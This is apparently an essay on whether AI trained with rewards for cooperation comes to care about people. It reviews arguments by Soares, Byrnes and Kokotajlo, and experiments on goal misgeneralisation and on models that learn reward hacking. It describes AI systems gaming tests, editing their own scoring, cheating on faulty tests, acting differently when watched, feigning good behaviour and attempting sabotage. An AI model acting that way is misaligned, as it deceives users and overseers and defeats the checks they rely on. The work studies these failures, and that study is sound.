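A model that came to care about reports of the neighbour's dinners, and not about the neighbour, would have turned the wrong means into an end. Soares expects something like this from AI in general. In *niceness is unnatural*, he accepts that training may leave an AI wanting some former means for its own sake, but gives three reasons to doubt that it would want people to fare well. His further argument, about what happens when an AI reflects on its aims, concerns whether care would last.

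### Kindness and its substitutes

Soares starts with evidence for a view he opposes, that perhaps any young mind ends up kind if it grows up among others and earns rewards for treating them well. People are good at spotting those who want a deal without caring about the other party. Those who don't care do worse as a result, which may be why sociopaths never took over the population.

He replies that kindness spread among our ancestors because kind people had more children, presumably because others trusted them and made alliances with them. But a long record of honesty would also win trust, and so would a mind that others can read. Software allies might even merge into one, which humans can't do. The newcomer's neighbour only needed someone reliable on Saturdays, so a woman who kept every bargain but felt nothing for him would have earned the same Thursdays in return.

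Soares also thinks human kindness is complex. Even a mind that wins trust by adopting some of other people's aims could do so in many ways. It might adopt more or fewer of them, be more or less patient, and be sensitive to different kinds of cheating. Humans do this in a way that suited their ancestors' lives and slow, energy-starved brains. An AI that did it differently might seem kind for years and then fail in a way nobody was watching for. For instance, power corrupts people, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI. *Human Values Are Contingent* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025) similarly traces friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and suggests that friendship, romance and family love blurred into general kindness because evolution took shortcuts.

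This makes it likely that an AI's kindness would differ from ours, but not that the difference would be disastrous. In a discussion of *What goals will AIs have?*, one commenter argues that an AI that maximises "schmellbeing", which is almost wellbeing, might do terrible things to get more of it. An AI that always tries to be "schmonest", which is almost honest, would be badly dysfunctional but wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. If that is right, the exact details of an AI's aim matter more when it pursues an outcome by whatever means work than when it acts from something like a character trait.

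Soares's remaining reason is that empathy may depend on how human brains work. People plausibly use the same machinery to model others and themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can set off something like pain. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* compares this to two circuits "writing to the same memory address". An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, and might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. The same rewards could then teach it something other than empathy.

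Soares uses empathy only as an example of a broader claim that matters more for Allport's idea. People turn certain means into ends through a particular mechanism, and because an AI learns through a different one, Soares expects it to turn means into ends "in some different way". Functional autonomy could therefore be common in AI systems and still rarely produce care.

### Evolution and learning within one lifetime

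Kindness became an end for humans through natural selection, not through the process Allport described. Kindness helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but they didn't have to want descendants first and then come to want kindness for its own sake. Functional autonomy requires that kind of change within one person, so the same woman who wanted free Thursdays has to come to want her neighbour to be well.

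Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social motives, raised this distinction in a reply to Soares. He agreed that it would be a bad idea to seek kind AIs through an evolution-like search in which several AIs benefit from cooperating. But he pointed out that shard theorists had never proposed that, since their theory is about learning within a lifetime. He also thought researchers could work out how the innate drives behind human kindness operate and adapt them to an AI without copying them exactly.

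*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) compares evolution to a company trying out different models and training methods, and lifetime learning to the training that adjusts a single model's weights. Soares's point about substitutes for kindness therefore applies most directly to the company's selection of models. If the company keeps whichever models users like best, it may keep a charming model as readily as a caring one.

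The point also applies to training a single model, because the training rule rewards any motive that produces the helpful reply. The argument from detail is somewhat weaker, because engineers could study how kindness works in living people without repeating the history that produced it. The argument about empathy is unaffected, because it concerns how a particular kind of mind learns.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares still used evolution to argue more generally that small departures from what developers want can become large ones as an AI grows more capable. He compared this to the human taste for sugary food. *A lot of people want kids*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the comparison to kindness. People care more about having children than about spreading their genes, and they invented birth control. An AI that cared about friendliness in the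 same way might pursue only a "pointless shadow" of it. This is a good reason not to assume that a process that favours an outcome will produce minds that want it. We can learn much less from it about how often training would go wrong, because evolution could not check what its creatures wanted and correct them.

### Rewards that never stopped

Training has more in common with lifetime learning, so it would help to know why people who start by trading favours sometimes end up kind. Byrnes attributes this to the human reward function, which already responds to other people. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he defines a desire as a learned idea that was active just before a reward and so now seems good as an end in itself. The brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. McClelland could have accepted this account of desire, but Byrnes adds two innate social rewards to familiar ones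 such as eating when hungry.

Sympathy Reward, as he calls it, makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to be suffering. Approval Reward makes her feel good when a friend, or someone she admires, feels good about her. Both can respond to thoughts alone. Someone who sees a large spider doesn't relax when she shuts her eyes, because the thought of a spider nearby is unpleasant too. Similarly, the newcomer can feel better just from knowing that her neighbour has food in the house.

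On this account, she never stopped being rewarded. She lost the free Thursdays and the car, but the neighbour still looked relieved when she arrived, and she could still imagine a friend admiring her for helping. If these rewards add 4 per trip and climbing the stairs subtracts 3, she could carry on for thirty years without any change in her reward function. Her helping would look functionally autonomous but still depend on rewards nobody had counted.

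That wouldn't make her selfish, because Sympathy Reward could cause a genuine desire for the neighbour to be well. If she is driven mostly by Approval Reward, though, she mainly wants people to think well of her, which is different from caring about the neighbour.

The favours may still have mattered. Byrnes thinks sympathy depends on whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy, and on how important that person seems. People also learn that it is good to have friends who will help them. Two years of childminding could have turned the old man from a stranger into a friend, strengthening a reward the newcomer was born with. She would then have come to care because of the favours, but carrying the shopping would never have become an end in itself.

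Sympathy Reward also has a drawback. If seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, people can get relief without helping, by looking away, persuading themselves that he is fine, or deciding that they never liked him. Byrnes is puzzled that people don't always do this, and suggests that they keep paying attention partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. But in the experiments that offered an easy escape, people who felt a lot of empathic concern still helped at a high rate. Byrnes could reply that they would have kept thinking about the sufferer after they left.

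Independent evidence supports part of this account. In *Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward*, Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki (2015) combined earlier brain studies and report that people experience reward both when they receive food or money and when they watch others receive it. This fits Sympathy Reward but doesn't show that it is innate. Byrnes traces both rewards to a small, hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he calls his specific examples speculative and "oversimplified at best".

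### Whether empathy comes free with learning

If Byrnes is right, an AI without these rewards would lack what keeps human kindness going. Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate the value of new ones from their similarity to old ones. Seeing someone else get a hug is a lot like getting one, so the brain should give it some of the same value. On this view, evolution would not have needed to add a special reward for empathy, and an AI that estimated values the same way might develop some empathy too.

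Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that people learn to tell similar things apart. Tofu looks like feta, but nobody who has tasted both likes one because she likes the other. Suppose a baby values her own hugs at 10, and at first values the sight of another child's hug at 5. That sight brings her no reward of its own, so if each disappointment removes a fifth of its value, as in the newcomer's case, only about 0.5 is left after ten. Millidge's effect may well occur, then, but it will fade unless something else sustains it.

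In the discussion below the post, Byrnes made the same argument about being nice for a payoff. As a child, he benefited when his parents were healthy and happy, but that stopped once he could support himself. He saw no reason why he would have permanently internalised concern for them when he had dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices. A commenter answered that people don't need to internalise niceness, because it brings good responses almost everywhere and they correctly expect that to continue. This would explain much everyday politeness, but not why the newcomer would tell the neighbour's doctor about his falls, knowing that the neighbour would be furious.

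Experience may contribute more than Byrnes allows. Heyes argues in *Empathy is not in our genes* that people learn to catch one another's feelings through social interaction. If so, an AI might be able to learn this too, given the right experience. But someone who catches another person's distress may just want to get away from it, so the AI would still need a motive to help.

### A robot that knows when someone is watching

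Byrnes applies his account to AI in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025). He expects an agent built mainly through reinforcement learning to have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately include one, which nobody yet knows how to do. Suppose a trainer secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, and would be deceptive and ruthless underneath.

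Turner's rubbish-collecting robot also had a trainer with a button, yet Turner expected it to want the rubbish cleared. The two predictions may differ because of what each robot can detect. Suppose the trainer watches half the time and gives a reward of 10 for every obedient act they see. A robot that can tell when the trainer is watching will learn to value obedience at about 10 when watched and 0 when alone. If obeying takes any effort, it will stop when alone. A robot that can't tell will value obedience at about 5 all the time, and will keep obeying unless the effort outweighs that value. So Byrnes's outcome becomes more likely as an AI becomes more aware of its situation, unless its trainers also detect what it does in private.

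People also know when they are alone, but on Byrnes's account they get some Approval Reward just from imagining what others would think. That makes them more reliable in private than an agent that values only the trainer's response.

Language models differ because they learn to imitate people who already have these social rewards. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Other researchers think this behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, since in 2025 he did not expect language models to lead to human-level general AI. But developers now train language models to be helpful, so it is important to know whether the behaviour is genuine and will last.

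His argument that the brain unlearns unrewarded desires also depends on learning that never stops, as he points out, so it is weaker for a model whose weights stay fixed after release.

### What rewarded cooperation could leave behind

*AI Goals Forecast* lists the aims that a powerful AI might have after training. It might follow its developers' written rules, their actual intentions, or a distorted version of either. It might want reward, or something that merely coincided with reward in training. For an AI that earned its rewards by cooperating, the main alternatives to care are approval, appearing helpful, completing tasks and reward itself. Any of these could produce the same helpful replies as care in training, but they would lead to different behavior in other situations. Care can also go wrong if it is too narrow.

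| What the AI wants | A situation in which this departs from people's good |
| --- | --- |
| Approval | A user hopes that a new lump can wait until after a holiday. The AI says that it can, because the user will be grateful. |
| To look helpful | The AI finds an error in a long report that nobody will check. It leaves the error in and writes a confident summary. |
| To complete the task | A manager wants a contract signed by Friday. The client has misunderstood the terms, and the AI gets the signature anyway. |
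| Reward | The AI discovers that it can edit the program that scores its work, and gives itself full marks. |
| People to feel good | A grieving user wants to face a loss honestly. The AI invents comforting stories about it. |

An AI that wants approval needs someone to be pleased with it, but one that wants to look helpful could be satisfied with a polished reply that nobody reads. An AI that wants reward might want to receive it, or might want to do whatever would have scored well in training. Kokotajlo includes both because the second aim could continue after scoring stops.

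The usual argument for reward as an aim is that an AI with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that tries to score well, and training will then correct it. Kokotajlo notes several objections, including that these cases may be too rare to matter and that most people don't become obsessed with their own reward systems, although drug addicts may be an exception.

An AI's desire to complete tasks can also attach to something trivial. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that has played thousands of video games in training and comes to want scores to go up. If someone later added a shiny score counter to the chat program it uses for work, the counter would distract it.

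The last row of the table is the closest to care. Byrnes warns that Sympathy Reward gives people some motivation to relieve unhappiness against the sufferer's wishes, for example by slipping antidepressants into someone's drink. He thinks people mostly resist this motivation because of Approval Reward. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might therefore be kind in a more dangerous way than most humans are.

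An AI could also come to value the resources it uses to help. Kokotajlo describes how this might happen during training. A model first learns to be a helpful assistant. Developers then train it on long tasks, and it learns that helping usually requires information, resources and other people's goodwill. At first it reasons each time about why these would be useful. That reasoning takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The model is left wanting information and resources for their own sake.

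This is functional autonomy in almost exactly Allport's sense, but it leads away from care. In the previous section, version A might have stopped checking for approval and simply helped, whereas here the helping drops out. Kokotajlo's story supports Soares's claim about different means better than the comparison with evolution does, because the change happens to a single system as it learns. But it is a story about how training might go, not experimental evidence.

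Rigoli conjectures that a means gains more value if it leads to reward in many contexts. If so, an AI would tend to value resources, which are useful for almost any task. It would also tend to value working out what users need, since an assistant has to do that in almost every conversation. Which of these became an end might depend on the tasks developers chose.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated the probability that each kind of aim would play a prominent part in an imagined AI of 2027. The probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one kind of aim could be prominent at once.

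| Aim | Kokotajlo | Colleague 1 | Colleague 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of the written rules or intentions | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Something that went along with reward, or was useful for many tasks | 50% | 80% | 50% |

These are guesses, and the estimates for reward range from 5 to 50 per cent, which suggests that nobody has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities. The three agreed more closely on whether the AI would have different aims in different situations, which each thought at least 80 per cent likely. Such an AI might put helping first when a user is in obvious danger and seek approval the rest of the time.

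### Aiming the training at care

Developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to reward and change it when they dislike the result. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* advises, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". One commenter pointed out that this assumes developers are trying to make AI safe. Those who are trying must also be able to recognise bad actions.

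According to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, human scorers make predictable mistakes, so a model that anticipates the mistakes will score higher than a kind one. Suppose scorers misjudge 30 of 1,000 conversations. A model that always does what is best for the user then earns 970 points, and one that gives the scorers whatever they want earns 1,000. If better scoring reduces the mistakes to 3, the first model earns 997 points and the second still earns 1,000. Training then favours the second model much less, but the kind model is still 3 points behind.

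A commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggested having an AI score replies against ethical standards, much as adults judge their own conduct. The scorer could catch flattery that a human would miss, but only if its judgement was good enough. It would also have trouble telling a model that cared from one that had learned what a caring reply looks like. The commenter thought the idea was progress, but not enough to be optimistic about.

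Developers could also try to give an AI something like human social rewards. Byrnes is interested in this, but in the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* he said he didn't mean that Approval Reward was definitely a great plan. Approval Reward also leads people to seek credit and avoid blame. Sympathy Reward is closer to care, but an AI that found users' suffering unpleasant might learn to stop reading their complaints.

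Training on human writing gives a more direct reason to doubt Soares's argument about empathy. He imagined an AI that models people very differently from how it models itself. But if Marks and colleagues are right, a language model's assistant is one of many characters the model learned from human text. The same network would then produce the assistant's replies and predict what users feel, which is fairly close to the shared machinery that Soares thinks human empathy may need.

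Byrnes's point about tofu and feta still applies, since a model can represent someone's distress without a motive to relieve it. But human writing also describes people who notice distress and then help, so a model that imitates them could learn to help as well as to recognize distress. This is the best reason to think that an AI's kindness might resemble ours despite its different history.

It is unclear whether that kindness would survive a great deal of reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues did not test this, and Kokotajlo treats it as an open question. Another commenter on *What goals will AIs have?* drew tentatively on research into how models exploit flawed scoring. If more than 90 per cent of the computation used in training goes into rewarding results, the commenter expects the model to exploit most errors in the reward, unless developers notice and fix them. A company that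 relies more on that kind of training can count less on what the model learned from human writing.

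## Experiments on what AI systems pursue after a means has been rewarded

Kokotajlo's assistant, which comes to want resources for their own sake, is imaginary, but researchers have seen something similar in much simpler systems. They have also begun to test the lasting effects of reward on language models.

### Keys that opened nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play a maze game with keys and treasure chests. Each key opened one chest and then disappeared. The agent earned a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key, so a key was only a means. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

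Suppose an agent is trained in a maze with three keys and six chests. Each key opens a chest, so the more keys the agent collects, the better it does. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, it needs only three keys. In the experiment, the trained agents still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which gained them nothing and delayed the reward. Pictures of keys in the corner of the screen showed what an agent was carrying, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect those pictures.

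Moos, the chimpanzee who worked for poker chips, slowed down when he already had plenty, but these agents did not, which suggests that they weren't collecting keys just to open chests. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an aim that only happened to match the intended one in training. They suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys partly because agents encounter keys more often than rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from.

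It is less clear that a means had turned into an end. In Allport's account, the agent would first have wanted chests, collected keys to open them, and only later wanted keys for their own sake. The researchers describe how the finished agents behaved, and those agents may have pursued keys from the start, opening chests whenever they passed one. An experimenter could check this by testing the same agent at several points in training. If it ignored spare keys early in training and collected them later, that would look much more like functional autonomy.

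The agents' persistence is also weak evidence, because they were no longer learning and could not discover from experience that spare keys were useless.

Another game in the same study casts doubt on the explanation that the agents persisted because they were acting on an old learned value. In CoinRun, the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. The training method uses two networks, an "actor" that chooses what to do and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence there made no noticeable difference.

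If the agent had been following the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran on through it all 114 times. The same rewards had produced one mistake in the critic and a different one in the agent's behavior, so the critic's estimates do not explain what the agent did.

Habit is harder to rule out. Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing an aim from a fixed routine by testing whether a path is better predicted by assuming that the agent is heading for a particular place or that it responds to each view in a fixed way. They tried this on artificial paths through a simple maze. The method gave a 0.9999 probability that a path leading reliably to the goal's former location came from something with a goal, and a 0.07 probability for a memorised route that failed when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly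 becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers did not apply it to the agents that collected keys.

### Rare cases and better training

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to go for it. Those were the only levels in which getting the coin was different from running to the end.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can fail to teach the intended goal if situations where pursuing a different goal scores worse are too rare. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 100, and training stops when the mouse's average score is within 2 percentage points of the maximum. A mouse that always runs to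 the corner loses at most 1 percentage point, so training may never correct it.

One proposed remedy is to have a second program choose the training mazes, searching for those where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, the program keeps putting the cheese elsewhere. In theory, an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. In experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong aim.

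The proof assumes that developers can train on cases where the two aims lead to different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those cases. The first assumption may be realistic for an AI that helps people, since developers can write as many conversations about flawed business plans as they like. The second is more doubtful, because the people who score replies can misjudge what is good for a user.

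### Language models and useless keys

These game-playing networks are much simpler than today's language models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, and that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the kind that would lead to catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat the key-collecting as a small-scale version of a catastrophe, but a system can still make a mistake that it is able to explain.

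*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test closer to current systems. A language-model agent moved around a grid in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal. It fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but useless objects like this still systematically influenced what the agent did.

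This agent was following a written prompt, and it probably pursued the key because keys are usually worth having in the text it had learned from. If so, an AI can pursue a useless means without ever having been rewarded for it. This makes the original experiment harder to interpret, because pursuing a means that has lost its use does not by itself show that reward turned it into an end.

### A reward function that confuses means with ends

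Developers can also make this mistake by rewarding an AI for a means as if it were an end. Many of them create the reward function by showing people pairs of outcomes, recording which one each person chooses, and having a program infer what people find rewarding. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how this can go wrong. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly infers she likes vegetables will keep serving them when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

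They show how much damage a small confusion can do with an imaginary world that has three states:

- In the ordinary state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with some small probability at each step, here 0.01.
- At the means, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the end.
- At the end, the reward is 20. The agent then returns to the ordinary state.

An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.186 a step, which is the highest possible average. The worst strategy is to reach the means and stay there, losing 1 at every step.

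The *value* of a state also counts the rewards that will follow. Measured from the ordinary state, the end has a value of about 19.8. The means has a value of about 18.6, although its own reward is −1, because the reward of 20 is only a step away. Marklund and colleagues describe a confused reward function as a mixture of the two quantities:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of confusion, from 0 (none) to 1 (treating value as if it were reward). The agent then maximizes the learned reward.

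| Confusion (β) | Learned reward at the means | Learned reward per step from moving on | What the agent does | True reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −1 | 0.19 | Moves on | 0.186 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 0.20 | Moves on | 0.186 |
| 7% | 0.37 | 0.20 | Stays at the means | −1 |
| 100% | 18.6 | 0.38 | Stays at the means | −1 |

The confusion does no harm at 5 per cent but produces the worst possible result at 7 per cent, with the change coming at about 6.1 per cent. Above that, the agent gets more total reward by staying where it is and collecting a small learned reward at every step than by collecting a large reward once every 102 steps.

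How much confusion it takes to produce the worst outcome depends on how valuable the end is and how hard it is to reach again. If the end is worth 200 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 0.001, about 0.6 per cent confusion is enough. If the end is worth 20 and the chance is 0.5, it takes about 63 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if the end is valuable enough and rare enough.

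This kind of confusion is easy to create. A common method shows someone two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose the one with more reward. But people also consider the agent's situation when each clip stops. They may prefer a clip that stops with the agent at the means, because they can see that the end comes next. If people choose this way and each clip shows a single step, the method learns value instead of reward, which is the bottom row of the table. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

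The theorem about the worst outcome covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect the confusion in real reward functions to be messier than their formula allows. They give a practical example from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play Atari games from a reward function inferred from people's judgements. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being nearly there.

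The means became an end here because a program inferred the wrong reward function from people's choices. The agent pursues that function perfectly and its motives don't change, so this failure differs from the one Allport's idea would lead us to expect in an AI. The result also assumes that the agent maximises its learned reward, and Turner argued that training need not produce such an agent.

### If helping became the end

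The example still shows what could happen if an AI came to value helpful acts instead of what is good for people, whether because its developers confused the two or because its own motives drifted. Most helpful acts are easy to repeat, but they often aim at something that happens once, such as a recovery, and that makes further help unnecessary.

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods, until the patient no longer needs therapy. An AI that learned from records of such sessions might treat each short success as a goal in itself. It would then have reason to keep asking the patient to resist for just one minute, for years, because a cured patient would stop coming.

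A scheme that installs stairlifts might let the newcomer's neighbour manage his shopping without her. If she valued carrying it for its own sake, she would have a reason not to tell him about the scheme, but if she cared about him, she would help him apply. This test separates the two motives more clearly than the spoiled meals do, because it makes her carrying unnecessary by giving him what it was for.

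The harm would be smaller where help does good immediately and the next person has a new problem. An AI that valued answering tax questions for its own sake would do little damage as long as its answers were right. The three-state example suggests more reason for concern about AI tutors, therapists and companions, which should become less necessary over time.

Human feedback may push an AI towards valuing actions themselves. According to Marklund and colleagues, Mark Ho and others found in 2015 that people often reward an action for being a good step, whether or not it has achieved anything yet. This is a sensible way to teach a child, who can work out what the steps are for, but a program that takes the feedback literally may learn to keep taking steps.

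### Training a model to cooperate

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded an AI for treating someone else well, which none of the experiments described so far did. They used Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion weights. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that copied the model's previous move. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the other player 0.

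The researchers trained several versions of the model with different rewards. A selfish version was rewarded with its own score, and a "utilitarian" version with the sum of both players' scores. A "deontological" version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated, and otherwise its reward was zero. Each version went through 1,000 rounds of training. In the prompt, the researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" and asked for the highest possible score, whichever reward they were using.

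The selfish version learned to defect, and the utilitarian version learned to cooperate. The deontological version almost never betrayed a cooperator, and it also learned to cooperate generally, although its reward didn't require that. In another run, a model trained for 500 rounds with a selfish reward and then for 500 more with a moral one. It became more cooperative and in later tests behaved much like models trained only with the moral reward, so its selfishness evidently depended on continued reward.

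The researchers then stopped training and had the models play four other games against an opponent who moved at random. One of these, Defective Coordination, reverses the lesson of the first game. If both players "cooperate", they score 1 each, if both "defect", they score 4 each, and if they choose differently, neither scores. Against a random opponent, a player who always cooperates earns the pair an average of 1 point a round, while one who always defects earns them 4.

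The utilitarian model had earned reward for the pair's total score, yet it cooperated almost every time, even when cooperating reduced the total. We would expect habit to produce the same pattern in the test with the charity's meals.

Its training explains why. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 2 points to the joint total whatever the other player does. So in training, aiming to cooperate and aiming to raise the total never called for different moves, much as the mouse rarely found cheese outside the corner.

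Other checks suggest that the models had learned something even narrower. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models mostly kept choosing the same word, so the morally trained models now looked selfish and the selfish one looked moral. Using new words for the moves disrupted their behavior less, but the models seemed to rely partly on the order in which the moves appeared. When the game became a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to do it alone, their answers were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training.

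*MoralReason* (2025) criticises this work because the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the moral lesson generalises. The objection is reasonable for the successes, such as the deontological model's refusal to betray cooperators in all five games. But the similarity makes the utilitarian model's failure more telling, since that model could not adapt even to a game that looked almost the same.

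Still, the model was very small by current standards and could only answer with one of two labels, without reasoning first. A larger model might well detect that the payoffs had changed. *Pedagogical Games* reports more encouraging results from training language models with moral rewards on games that contained only numbers. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive settings. The reduction occurred only with public goods games, in which several players decide what to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and not with games between two players who could repay each other. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

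The structure of the games may explain that contrast. In a two-player game of repayment, a good move is always a response to one partner, rather like the newcomer's bargain with her neighbour. In a public goods game, a contribution helps people who may give nothing back, which perhaps makes it easier to learn something that applies elsewhere. But doing less harm doesn't show that a model cares, since a model that had become more cautious or more inclined to follow rules would also do less harm.

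### Learned cheating that spread

Rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can also lead to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where those cheats earned reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to pretend to be better behaved than it was, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and attempt sabotage, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these other behaviours.

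The most interesting result for the question of care came from changing only how the training instructions described cheating. When they presented it as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct did not follow, even though the acts and the rewards were the same.

We would not expect this if training only strengthened whatever act came before the reward. It fits better with the idea of Marks and colleagues that training selects a character. Cheating against instructions suggests a character who is untrustworthy in other ways, but cheating with permission does not. If so, the effect of rewarding help may also depend on what the help seems to be for. A model that believes it is helping in order to score well might acquire a different character from one that believes it is helping because someone is in trouble, even if both write the same replies. The experiment does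 not test this, because it changed only the meaning of cheating.

MacDiarmid's experiment resembles the one in which children who expected a certificate lost interest in drawing. In both, the same activity had different effects depending on the apparent reason for doing it. But the children's motive weakened, while in MacDiarmid's experiment the framing changed how far a newly learned behaviour spread.

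### Changed weights and changed circumstances

The training in MacDiarmid's study changed the model's weights, so what the model learned carried over to every new conversation. A model can also change its behaviour because of something it has just read, while its weights stay the same. These two kinds of change can look identical in a single conversation.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the second kind of change in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw in a shared file that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

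Vaid then gave agents a second problem without showing them a teammate's work. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. This looks like an aim that has outlived the circumstances that produced it, but most of the effect depended on the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a gap of 7 points instead of 38.

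The newcomer has no such division, because everything she experiences changes the brain she acts with. With an AI, starting a new conversation provides a simple extra check. If a model is considerate after an hour of friendly talk but not in a new conversation, the talk made it considerate, and reward has not given it a lasting concern for anyone.

Vaid's experiments also come close to removing a payoff. For some agents, the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered, but most agents cheated even without it. One likely reason is that the teammate's code showed them a method that worked on a test they could not pass honestly. The agents may have been using the one solution available to them, which, like a habit, could be mistaken for a commitment to cheating.

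The same set-up is a version of the second test, because an agent can get a pass mark without doing the job. An agent had reason to cheat if it wanted to pass, but not if it wanted to give the user working code. Most of the models Vaid tested cheated far more after seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That rules out a simple desire for acceptance as its main aim in those tasks. It doesn't show that the model cared about the user, because a model that wanted only to follow its instructions would also have reported the test.

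It also partly answers the objection that language models understand too much to make the keys-and-chests mistake. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, but many broke it, and some justified this in their written reasoning by citing the earlier acceptance.

### Which of the three tests these experiments ran

The three tests for care also apply to these systems. But stopping the rewards reveals little about an AI that no longer learns, unless the AI finds out that the rewards have stopped.

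| Study | Remove the payoff | Offer another route to the payoff | Make the old act useless and a new act useful | What the result supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langosco and colleagues | Spare keys had no use, but learning had stopped | No | Partly; agents kept collecting keys before opening the last chest | A mistaken aim, or a flexible habit |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by moving the cheese | Training on the right cases reduces mistaken aims |
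| *Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | The key had no use | No | No | Attraction to a useless object, without reward for it |
| Marklund and colleagues | No; mostly a mathematical argument | No | No | A small confusion of means with ends can be disastrous |
| Tennant and colleagues | Rewards stopped, but so did learning | No | Yes; the utilitarian model kept cooperating | A learned move, not concern for the joint result |
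| *Pedagogical Games* | Not in the reported results | Not in the reported results | Only the new acts | Less harmful behaviour in new settings |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | No | Yes, cheating earned the reward | Only the new acts | Cheating can spread, depending on its framing |
| Vaid | Partly, by withdrawing approval | Yes, cheating passed the test | Only a new problem | Strong effects of context, with fixed weights |

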